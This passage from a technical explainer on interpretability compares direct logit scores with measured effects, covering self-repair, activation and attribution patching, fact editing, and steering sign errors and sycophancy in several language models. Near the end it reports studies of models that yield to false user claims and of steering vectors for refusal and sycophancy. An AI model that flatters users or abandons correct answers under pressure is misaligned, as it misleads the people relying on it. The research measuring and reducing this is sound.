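A negative loss means the right name's lead grew, so in the three smallest models, removing heads that favoured the right name slightly increased its lead. When the researchers kept the copy-suppressing heads and the main backup heads at their normal outputs in the 410M model, the loss rose from −0.07 to 0.73, close to the direct score of the removed heads.

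Smaller models have more suppression to release, about 1.1 logits in the 410M model and 0.2 in the 12B model. Larger models still respond to the damage, but their responses offset less of it. Direct scores may therefore predict total effects better in larger models, at least for this task. A repair rate measured in a small Pythia model also may not apply to a larger one.

#### Whether the repair is a reaction

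Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the opposition is present all along, whereas the word "repair" suggests a backup that switches on after damage. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge factual statements as true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the asserted fact. In each model, one or two MLP neurons were especially important. Giving these neurons the activations they had on the other statement in the pair removed 53% to 57% of the right verdict's lead.

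The researchers then set those neurons to a range of values and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution followed roughly a straight line:

contribution = baseline + γλ

Here λ is 1 at the neuron's normal activation, −1 at its activation on the opposite statement, and 0 halfway between. For 52 of the components γ was negative, so their support for the verdict fell as the neuron's signal grew stronger. One such component in Gemma-2-9B went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal. Comparing only the normal model with an ablated one would have made this component appear to compensate for the ablation. Components that switch on below some threshold would not have produced a straight line.

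The proportion with negative γ may not hold for other components, because Ahmad and colleagues chose these 81 for weights that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". The task also had only two possible verdicts. On the sentences with Mary and John, however, seven of the ten GPT-2 small heads that the intervention could affect followed the same kind of line, all with negative slopes. Changes in normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30%, because exchanging one normal activation for another doesn't necessarily shorten the final vector, and the measurement was of a difference between answers.

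If later components respond in proportion, steering is harder than the direct score suggests but still predictable. In the worked example, halving head A removed 0.8 and later components restored 0.6, or three-quarters. If this proportion holds for other scaling factors, head A behaves as if its score were 0.4 instead of 1.6. The tie between "Warsaw" and "London" then moves from α = 0.81 to

α = 1 − 0.3/0.4 = 0.25

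In the experiments, the straight line held only between λ = 1 and λ = −1. Beyond that, the response levelled off.

The same scale shows why ablations can be hard to compare. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. On the true statement, setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −4, which pushes the model much further toward "false" than a real false statement does. On the false statement, it gives λ = +4, which exaggerates the neuron's normal signal. Zero ablation would thus push both verdicts toward "false", although one might expect it to remove the information that distinguishes the two statements.

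### Components that act through others

Some components have little or no direct score but a large total effect. For example, the early MLP layers that add facts at the word "Poland" contribute nothing directly at the last position, but later heads depend on their output. *The Hydra Effect* found that even at the last position, early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect.

The opposite mismatch occurred in an experiment on a different task. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream of Gemma3-27B, a Google model, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The researchers split the MLP layers' outputs into features, each with an activation and a fixed output direction, using a second network trained to imitate those layers. They scored each feature as

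score = activation × (output direction · (unembedding vector of "Yes" − unembedding vector of "No"))

The 200 features with the most positive scores had no meaningful effect on detection. Resetting the 200 features with the most negative scores lowered the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%.

In the second result, the researchers reset the "No" features to the activations they have when no concept is injected. These features are normally active, and the injected vector partly switches them off. Resetting them switched them back on, so the model again answered "No", which agrees with their negative scores. Removing them should instead make "Yes" more likely. In the reverse of the reset experiment, copying the features' activations from runs with an injected concept into runs without one raised detection to as much as 25.1%.

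The real mismatch is between the positive features' direct scores and their measured effects. One possible explanation is that their activations were about the same with and without the injected concept. Resetting them would then change little, however much they added to the logit of "Yes". The same could happen with the Poland prompt if a head added 2 logits to "Warsaw" regardless of the country in the prompt. Its score would be high, but replacing its output with the one from a prompt about France would have no effect.

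The same study also found features that act through other components. In layers soon after the injection, many features responded to the added vector and suppressed the later "No" features. Ablating all of these earlier features roughly doubled the activation of the most important "No" feature. Ablating only the highest-ranked ones reduced detection modestly, because the evidence was spread across a very large number of features. The earlier features' influence depends on how well their outputs match the inputs of the "No" features, which a dot product with unembedding vectors doesn't measure.

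### Measuring the total effect with activation patching

The most direct remedy is to alter the component and run the rest of the model. Activation patching does this with an output from another prompt, so it is the same operation as resample ablation. To find which heads carry information about Poland, a researcher could:

1. Write a second prompt that is identical except that it asks about France, with the same number of tokens.
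2. Run the model on the Poland prompt and record the logit difference between "Warsaw" and "London".
3. Run it on the France prompt and save every head's output.
4. Run the Poland prompt again, replace one head's output with the saved one, and let all later layers recompute.
5. Subtract the original logit difference from the new one, then repeat for the next head.

A result of −0.2 means the replacement moved the model 0.2 logits toward "London". The second prompt determines what the test measures. Changing "Poland" to "France" tests for information about the country, while changing "London" to "Rome" tests for information about the stated answer. *The Hydra Effect* reports that results from single replacements vary considerably, so it helps to average over several.

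Measuring the effect takes a lot of compute because each component requires its own altered run. The experiment with the Chinchilla model used 15 replacements for each of 32 attention layers and 32 MLP layers, so it required about 960 altered runs per prompt, or more than a million in all.

Patching measures the effect of one particular change to one component. If two heads can each supply the same fact, patching either one alone may have little effect, even though patching both would change the answer. The result also may not hold for a different scaling factor. It therefore makes sense to measure the exact intervention used for steering as well.

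### Estimating it with attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the results of all these replacements at once. It needs a run on each prompt and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to obtain gradients. If c is a component's output on the original prompt and c′ its output on the second one, then

estimated total effect = g · (c′ − c)

where g is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to c, taken through all later layers. If no later component reacted and σ stayed the same, g would equal d/σ, and the estimate would be the change in the direct score.

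The estimate has a sign. For head A, c is (0.9, 0.2, 0). Suppose that c′ is half of that, (0.45, 0.1, 0), so that the replacement does the same as halving the head. Using d = (2, −1, 0) gives the direct prediction:

2 × (−0.45) + (−1) × (−0.1) = −0.8

If later components respond as in the earlier example, the gradient might be g = (0.4, 0.2, 0), which gives

0.4 × (−0.45) + 0.2 × (−0.1) = −0.2

The negative sign means a shift toward "London", and the size now allows for the 0.6 that later components restore.

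A gradient describes only small changes, so the method fails when a later component is saturated, meaning that a small change in its input hardly affects its output. Suppose that a later head gives "London" a raw attention score 6 higher than that of everything else combined, so its attention weight on "London" is 0.9975. An earlier component supplies all 6 points of that advantage, and each unit of attention adds 4 logits to "London". Removing the earlier component reduces the attention weight to 0.5 and moves the logit difference by about 2.0 toward "Warsaw". But near a weight of 1, the softmax is almost flat. The gradient of the weight is 0.9975 × 0.0025, or about 0.0025 per point, so the estimate is

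4 × 6 × 0.0025 = 0.06

The estimate has the right sign but is more than 30 times too small, so a researcher who looked only at the largest estimates would miss the component. Patching the highest-ranked components can correct estimates that are too large, but it won't recover components that the ranking left out.

### How well the estimates match measurements

In *Lexical Reference Frames*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several estimates with measured effects in SmolLM3-3B and OLMo3-7B. They removed what an attention layer, an MLP layer or a whole transformer layer had written at one position, left earlier positions unchanged, and ran the rest of the model. They measured the change in the mean-centred logit of the token the model had predicted. The table shows each estimate's correlation with this change, averaged over layers, with SmolLM3 first and OLMo3 second.

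| Estimate | Attention layers | MLP layers | Whole layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct score | 0.13 / 0.18 | 0.04 / 0.12 | 0.08 / 0.14 |
| Attribution patching | 0.75 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.71 | 0.62 / 0.68 |
| LexFrame[1] | 0.79 / 0.85 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.90 |

LexFrame[1], the paper's proposed method, passes the residual stream through the remaining layers twice, once with the component's output and once without it, and takes the difference in the final logit. It simplifies only the earlier positions, where it replaces attention with a typical output predicted by linear regression. This is very close to measuring the effect directly, so the high correlations are not surprising. Because the method also has to compute the remaining layers, it does not obviously save computation over the direct measurement.

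Comparing the other two rows is more useful. Attribution patching was almost as accurate as LexFrame[1] for attention layers but clearly less accurate for MLP layers. Gu and colleagues conclude that later layers respond almost linearly to attention outputs and much less linearly to MLP outputs. This is encouraging for steering experiments that scale attention heads, although the test removed whole attention layers, not single heads.

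The very low correlations for direct scores are strong evidence against using them to estimate total effects throughout a network, but weaker evidence against using them to find late heads that separate two answers. The test used Wikipedia text and a single token's logit, so support shared by two competing answers did not cancel. It also computed the direct score by applying the final normalisation to the stream at the component's own layer, whereas the usual method uses σ from the end of the network. Most importantly, the average gives early and middle layers as much weight as late ones, and researchers mostly use direct scores for late heads. In the Chinchilla model, direct scores and measured effects agreed much better in the late layers.

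### Directions for reading and directions for steering

The same paper tested whether the best direction for measuring a token's logit is also the best one for changing it. At an intermediate layer, the unembedding vector approximates neither direction well. Halfway through OLMo3-7B, it was on average about 75 degrees away from the gradient of the token's logit.

Gu and colleagues tried to make each model's second-ranked prediction overtake its first by moving the residual stream at one position. They increased the size of the move from 1% to 100% of the stream's length and stopped when the prediction changed. They counted a change as clean if the predictions for all other tokens shifted by less than 0.1 nats.

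| Direction of the move | Predictions changed | Changed cleanly |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between unembedding vectors | 69% / 81% | 49% / 57% |
| Gradient of the logit difference | 95% / 97% | 63% / 67% |
| Direction chosen to affect only the two tokens | 90% / 97% | 73% / 85% |

Moving along the gradient changes the logit difference by a given amount with the smallest move, but it can also change the logits of other words. In the worked example, adding 0.2 × d, or (0.4, −0.2, 0), raises the logit difference by 1. It raises "Warsaw" by 0.8 and lowers "London" by 0.2, but it also raises "the" by 0.4. Adding (0, −1, 0) also raises the logit difference by 1, but it lowers only "London" and leaves "Warsaw" and "the" unchanged. This move is more than twice as long.

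The researchers found the more selective direction at an intermediate layer by calculating which small move would come closest to the desired change at the end of the network. This took about 30 forward and 30 backward passes. They had to repeat it for every prompt because the best direction depends on the context, which a fixed steering vector can't adapt to. The test also used an easy target, since the model's second choice is usually the token that needs the smallest change. A stated answer that starts several logits behind would need a larger move, for which the first-order calculation is less reliable.

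## Why a located component may not be a usable control

Researchers often support a claim about a component by altering it and showing that the model's behaviour changes. This doesn't show whether altering another component would have worked just as well, whether the intervention changed only what the researcher intended, or whether it would work in another model.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

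Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing shows which layer to edit. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly and calculated two numbers for each fact at each of several layers. The first measures how much of the right answer's probability returns when the MLP outputs around that layer are restored in a noisy run:

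tracing effect = (probability after restoring − probability with noise) / (normal probability − probability with noise)

The second measures how well an edit at that layer makes the model give a new, false answer:

edit success = (new answer's probability after the edit − before) / (1 − before)

The edits used ROME, the method with which Meng and colleagues made a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris. If knowing where a fact is stored helps to edit it, edits should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects for that fact.

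Edits were not more successful where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, the default for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The relationship is weak partly because ROME worked at almost every layer tested. Its average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods, and other goals such as erasing a fact or reinforcing it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left more for the tracing effect to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped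 most when the edit had to produce the right answer from the same noisy input that causal tracing uses.

Hase and colleagues hypothesize that locating a fact and editing it require different information. Causal tracing shows where a normal run carries information about the fact, while editing requires knowing where a change would most influence the answer. Many layers may be able to supply a fact even though only some of them do, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. Hase and colleagues also point out a difficulty with this hypothesis, which is that swapping layers usually damages a transformer badly, so it ought to matter where information enters the residual stream.

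Causal tracing was still useful for choosing the token, because it drew attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better than at other tokens. The study also concerns permanent weight changes in models with up to 6 billion parameters, so it doesn't directly test whether direct scores are a good guide to steering.

### Wrong signs in mathematics

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) tests this more directly, using wrong plus and minus signs in mathematics. This is not factual recall, but the same method suits the choice between two tokens. In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B calculated the determinant of a 4×4 matrix and wrote a minus sign where the procedure requires a plus. This changed −120 to +120 and the final answer from 83 to 323, although the rest of the arithmetic was right.

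The researchers collected 1,528 errors of this kind and 1,725 correct solutions from five models. The problems involved determinants or integration by parts, a calculus technique whose formula contains a minus sign. For each case, they gave the model its own solution, cut off just before the sign, and measured the lead, which is the logit of the sign it had written minus the logit of the other sign.

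Applying the unembedding after every layer showed that the lead usually peaked late. Depending on the model and task, the peak was in the last quarter of the network for 70% to 100% of errors with a final lead of at least 2 logits. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, had some of the latest peaks, with 97% in the last quarter on determinants and 100% on integration by parts.

#### Layers that favour minus and layers that amplify

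In most of the models, a few late MLP layers contributed strongly to the written sign, as measured by their direct scores. The table gives the average score of one such layer in each model on determinants. A positive score means the layer supports the sign the model wrote.

| Model and layer | Wrong minus | Wrong plus | Correct plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B, L75 | +1.74 | −0.72 | −1.02 |
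| Gemma-3-27B, L58 | +2.18 | −0.98 | +2.30 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, L79 | +1.13 | +2.99 | +3.38 |
| Phi-4, L39 | +0.97 | +1.56 | +2.12 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, L39 | +0.18 | −0.14 | +0.99 |

Qwen's L75 pushes towards minus whichever sign the model writes. The model can still write a plus because L77, two layers later, often pushes the other way. Llama's L79 amplifies whichever sign is already ahead. Gemma's L58 pushes towards minus when the model makes an error, but towards plus when the model correctly writes plus. Its role therefore depends on the case, as with the heads that change role between prompts.

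No layer chosen for the experiments always favoured plus. Agarwal and colleagues suggest this is because mathematical writing marks negative results with a minus but usually leaves the plus off positive ones. Another of these layers, L78 in Qwen, already favoured minus before instruction tuning. This fits their explanation, but they didn't measure how often the signs occur in training text.

#### Subtracting one direction

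To steer the models, the researchers took the unembedding vector of "−" minus that of "+", adjusted it for the final normalisation and scaled it to length 1. Call the result v. They then changed the outputs m of two late MLP layers at the position before the sign:

m → m + (α − 1)(m · v)v

This scales only the part of the output that lies along v. The paper describes the same operation by its dose, 1 − α. Setting α = 0 removes that part, and setting α = −2 reverses and doubles it. The next table shows how often α = −2 changed which sign had the higher logit, with determinants first and integration by parts second.

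| Model | Wrong minus | Correct minus | Correct plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 39% / 54% | 59% / 37% | 10% / 0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 34% / 76% | 63% / 75% | 79% / 93% |
| Phi-4 | 3% / 4% | 1% / 0% | 4% / 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% / 81% | 95% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 28% / 37% | 42% / 0% | 0% / no cases |

These figures combine the batch used to develop the method with the held-out batch. On held-out integration problems alone, the intervention changed 13 of Llama's 14 wrong minus signs (93%), the best result for any model and task. In Phi-4, it changed only 3 of 68 wrong signs on the same task and 5 of 122 on determinants. A random direction of the same size changed 1 of 923 wrong minus signs across all models and both tasks, so the effects were specific to v.

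In Llama, the intervention changed 131 of 138 correct minus signs on determinants and all 24 on integration by parts, but no correct plus signs. The direction distinguishes minus from plus, not whether the sign is correct, so subtracting it helps only someone who already knows that the minus is a mistake. In Mistral, the intervention also changed most of the correct plus signs.

Another experiment suggests that these layers carry little information about whether a sign is wrong. The researchers replaced a layer's output on an error with its average output on correct solutions that had the same written sign. In Llama, this repaired 8 of 189 determinant errors at L79 and none at L77.

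All these results concern the logits at a single token in text the model had already written. The researchers couldn't test complete new solutions on a large scale, partly because strong interventions often left solutions without a readable final answer.

#### What the preregistered tests showed

Before examining the held-out cases, the researchers recorded six predictions for each model and the result each prediction needed to pass. Among other things, they predicted that the sign would be decided late, that the chosen layers would have positive direct scores, and that steering would change errors but a random direction would not. For Phi-4, they predicted that steering would fail.

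Of 29 scored predictions, 23 passed, 5 narrowly missed and 1 clearly failed. Four of the narrow misses were in Gemma, where the layers recorded in advance were not the strongest. The clear failure was in Qwen, where v separated the two signs at L79 but not at the two layers named in advance. One of the passes, Llama's steering test on determinants, was exploratory because the researchers added it later.

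### Margin and redundancy

Phi-4 was hard to steer mainly because its logit lead for the wrong sign was so large. In the development batch, its median lead on determinants was 17.8 logits, compared with roughly 5.5 to 7.5 in Gemma, Llama and Qwen and less in Mistral. On integration by parts, 29 of Phi's 40 leads were at least 28 logits. A strong version of the intervention roughly halved Phi's leads, but it changed only the two errors with the smallest leads, 3.5 and 3.75.

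The first-order formula for scaling explains much of this. On held-out determinant errors, the direct scores of Phi's two steered layers averaged 1.665 and 1.156, or 2.82 together. At α = −2 the predicted change is therefore −3 × 2.82, or about −8.5 logits. The measured change was −8.0, though the agreement is partly luck, because steering L37 alone lowered the lead by 3.1 logits instead of the predicted 5.0. With an average lead of 19.5 logits, the two signs would tie only at

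α = 1 − 19.5/2.82 = −5.9

Llama's two steered layers had a combined score of 2.78, almost the same as the other model's. But Llama's logit lead was between 5.5 and 7.5, so the two logits become equal at an α between −1.0 and −1.7, which is within the range tested. The two models therefore differ mostly in the size of the lead.

The margin is an ordinary logit difference that can be measured in an unaltered run, although Agarwal and colleagues write that only an intervention can measure margin and redundancy. A researcher can combine the margin with the direct scores to estimate in advance whether a given α is likely to be enough. Llama, whose L79 amplifies, was easier to steer on both tasks than Qwen, which has the clearest fixed preference for minus. This doesn't fit well with their other suggestion, that layers with a fixed preference are easier to steer than layers that amplify.

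Redundancy also contributed to Phi's resistance to steering. About 15 of its late MLP layers supported the written sign, and the two steered layers supplied only 19% of the MLP layers' positive contributions on determinants and 26% on integration by parts. Phi is therefore the best-localised model only in how late the decision appears, since many layers contribute to it.

Replacing the outputs of the 15 highest-scoring layers with averages lowered the lead on determinants by only 1.34 logits. This probably understates what the layers contribute together, since Phi wrote a minus in 88% of its errors and the average outputs may favour minus. A five-layer ablation is also hard to interpret, because it lowered the lead by 0.19 logits, while ablating 40 random sets of five layers lowered it by 2.70 on average.

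Redundancy is clearer in Llama. On held-out integration errors, ablating five chosen layers together lowered the average lead by 7.1 logits, from 14.6 to 7.5, while ablating the best single layer lowered it by 3.5. Yet ablating all five changed the sign of the logit difference in only 1 of 21 cases, so even a large total effect may not change the answer.

Stronger interventions could override Phi's output. At α = −11, steering one layer changed 29 of 40 integration errors, but it lowered the lead by an average of 31.3 logits, more than the largest lead in the set. With α instead calculated for each error from its own lead and measured response, steering two layers changed 5 of 10 determinant errors and 2 of 6 integration errors. Using this method in practice would require measuring each prompt's response first.

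#### Single attention heads

No single attention head accounted for the wrong signs. The researchers ablated between 5 and 12 candidate heads per model, which reduced the lead on held-out errors by at most 0.45 logits and never changed a sign. In Qwen, switching off all the attention in layer 77 also corrected no errors.

The direct scores were misleading in both directions. Phi's L36H33 scored higher than any single MLP layer in that model, at +2.89 on determinants and +3.99 on integration by parts. But removing it lowered the lead by at most 0.46 logits, and the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment. Gemma's L60H5 scored almost zero on integration by parts, but removing it lowered the lead by 1.01 logits in the development batch, probably because later MLP layers used its output. Because direct scores helped select the candidates, the search could have missed other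 heads that act indirectly.

### What the intervention actually changes

Even an intervention that reliably changes the answer may work for a different reason than the researcher intended. In the multiple-choice experiments by Gao and colleagues, for example, steering often followed the answer letters instead of their meanings.

A few directions in the residual stream most affect the logit differences between the letters. The part of the steering vector along these directions made up only 15.4% of its squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect, while the rest produced 1.0%. Removing the letter-related part didn't make steering follow the meaning more closely, so that part wasn't masking a stronger effect on meaning.

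The position from which they took the activations to build the vector mattered just as much. A vector built from activations immediately before the answer shifted the probability difference between the answer letters by 0.218. One built from activations at the end of the described situation, before the model had read the answer options, shifted it by only 0.004. A vector made by averaging the gradients of the letters' logit differences had about twice the effect of the original, which again suggests that the original mostly acted on the letters' logits.

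Changing the order of the options and replacing A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with numbers helped separate each option's letter from its position. In all four models, steering followed the letter, or its counterpart in the new set, more than the position. In three models, it also followed the letter or counterpart more than the option's meaning, but in Qwen2.5-7B it followed the meaning more.

A model's multiple-choice results can also differ from what it writes in free text. Gao and colleagues tested published steering vectors for refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) on two Llama-2 models. The refusal vector greatly raised the score of the intended multiple-choice answer but didn't increase refusal in free text. The sycophancy vector slightly lowered its multiple-choice score but made the free-text replies more sycophantic. Three language models judged the replies,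 and their ratings agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 180.

### Weakening an unwanted behaviour and a wanted one

A model that stops giving in to false claims may also stop accepting corrections. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured the two behaviours separately in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. If the model first answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?". If it first answered wrongly, the user supplied a reference note that supported the right answer. This gives two rates:

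yielding rate = correct answers abandoned under pressure / correct first answers

updating rate = wrong answers corrected after evidence / wrong first answers

A good intervention should lower the yielding rate without lowering the updating rate. Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B yielded 70.5% of the time and updated 60.7% of the time, averaged over the four datasets. Qwen3-8B yielded 17.1% of the time and updated 53.7% of the time. Framing the same evidence as the user's own opinion made all four models less likely to update.

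Ma and colleagues first trained the models on pairs of preferred and rejected replies to make them resist pressure. This lowered the yielding rate in 12 of 16 model-dataset combinations, but in 9 of those 12 it also lowered the updating rate for at least one way of presenting the evidence. The worst case was Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking dataset, where yielding fell by 32.9 percentage points and updating by 53.7.

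The count of 9 includes some very small losses, such as a 1.2-point fall that occurred with only one way of presenting the evidence. The trade-off is also not inevitable, since the same training cut Llama-3.1-8B's yielding by 41.9 points and raised its updating by 9.6 points on questions about less well-known people and things. Training for both goals together still produced a trade-off in 7 of the 16 combinations.

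To look for a cause, the researchers used attribution patching to rank the components behind each behaviour. On one dataset, the two behaviours shared 32 to 45 of their top 50 MLP neurons and 26 to 35 of their top 50 attention heads, depending on the model. The average changes in the residual stream also pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.40 and 0.84.

Some of this similarity may come from the design. The researchers compared both pressure and evidence with a run that had no second message, so both differences include the effect of receiving any reply. Comparing each message with a neutral reply of similar length would help isolate what pressure and evidence have in common.

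They then tried to separate the behaviours by removing from each steering vector the part that pointed along the other. If y is the yielding vector and u the updating vector, the new yielding vector is

y − [(y · u) / (u · u)]u

The number of settings that raised both measures of updating without raising yielding increased from 5 to 10 out of 36. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because the test had only about 120 questions. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, a gain of 1.3 points in updating is one more question. The best result for Gemma-3-4B came from steering attention heads with the original vectors, which lowered yielding by 10.3 points and raised updating by 6.2.

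The same problem arises when researchers steer a model between the remembered answer and the one stated in the prompt. For example, strengthening the copy-suppressing heads made GPT-2 less accurate on true prompts. An evaluation should therefore include prompts where the stated answer corrects a wrong remembered one, and count how often the model still gives the stated answer.

### Transfer to other models and a better way to choose heads

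The difference between Phi-4 and Llama is part of a wider problem. *Steering off Course* (April 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, whereas earlier studies had usually tried them on only a few. The effects varied widely, with many models showing no improvement and some getting worse. A researcher who applies the same method to a new model therefore needs to choose the components and α again and repeat the tests.

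Locating components can still improve steering when the selection method measures their effect on the output being steered. *Generative Causal Mediation* (February 2026) selects attention heads by how much they affect a whole response instead of a single token. Steering these heads worked better than steering random heads or heads chosen with probes, which are classifiers trained to detect a property from a model's activations. Unlike a measured effect on the response, a probe's success doesn't show that a head influences what the model writes, because the probe may detect information the model never uses.

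Scoring the whole response would also suit the experiments on capitals, where Pythia-1.4b often named the city several tokens into its answer.
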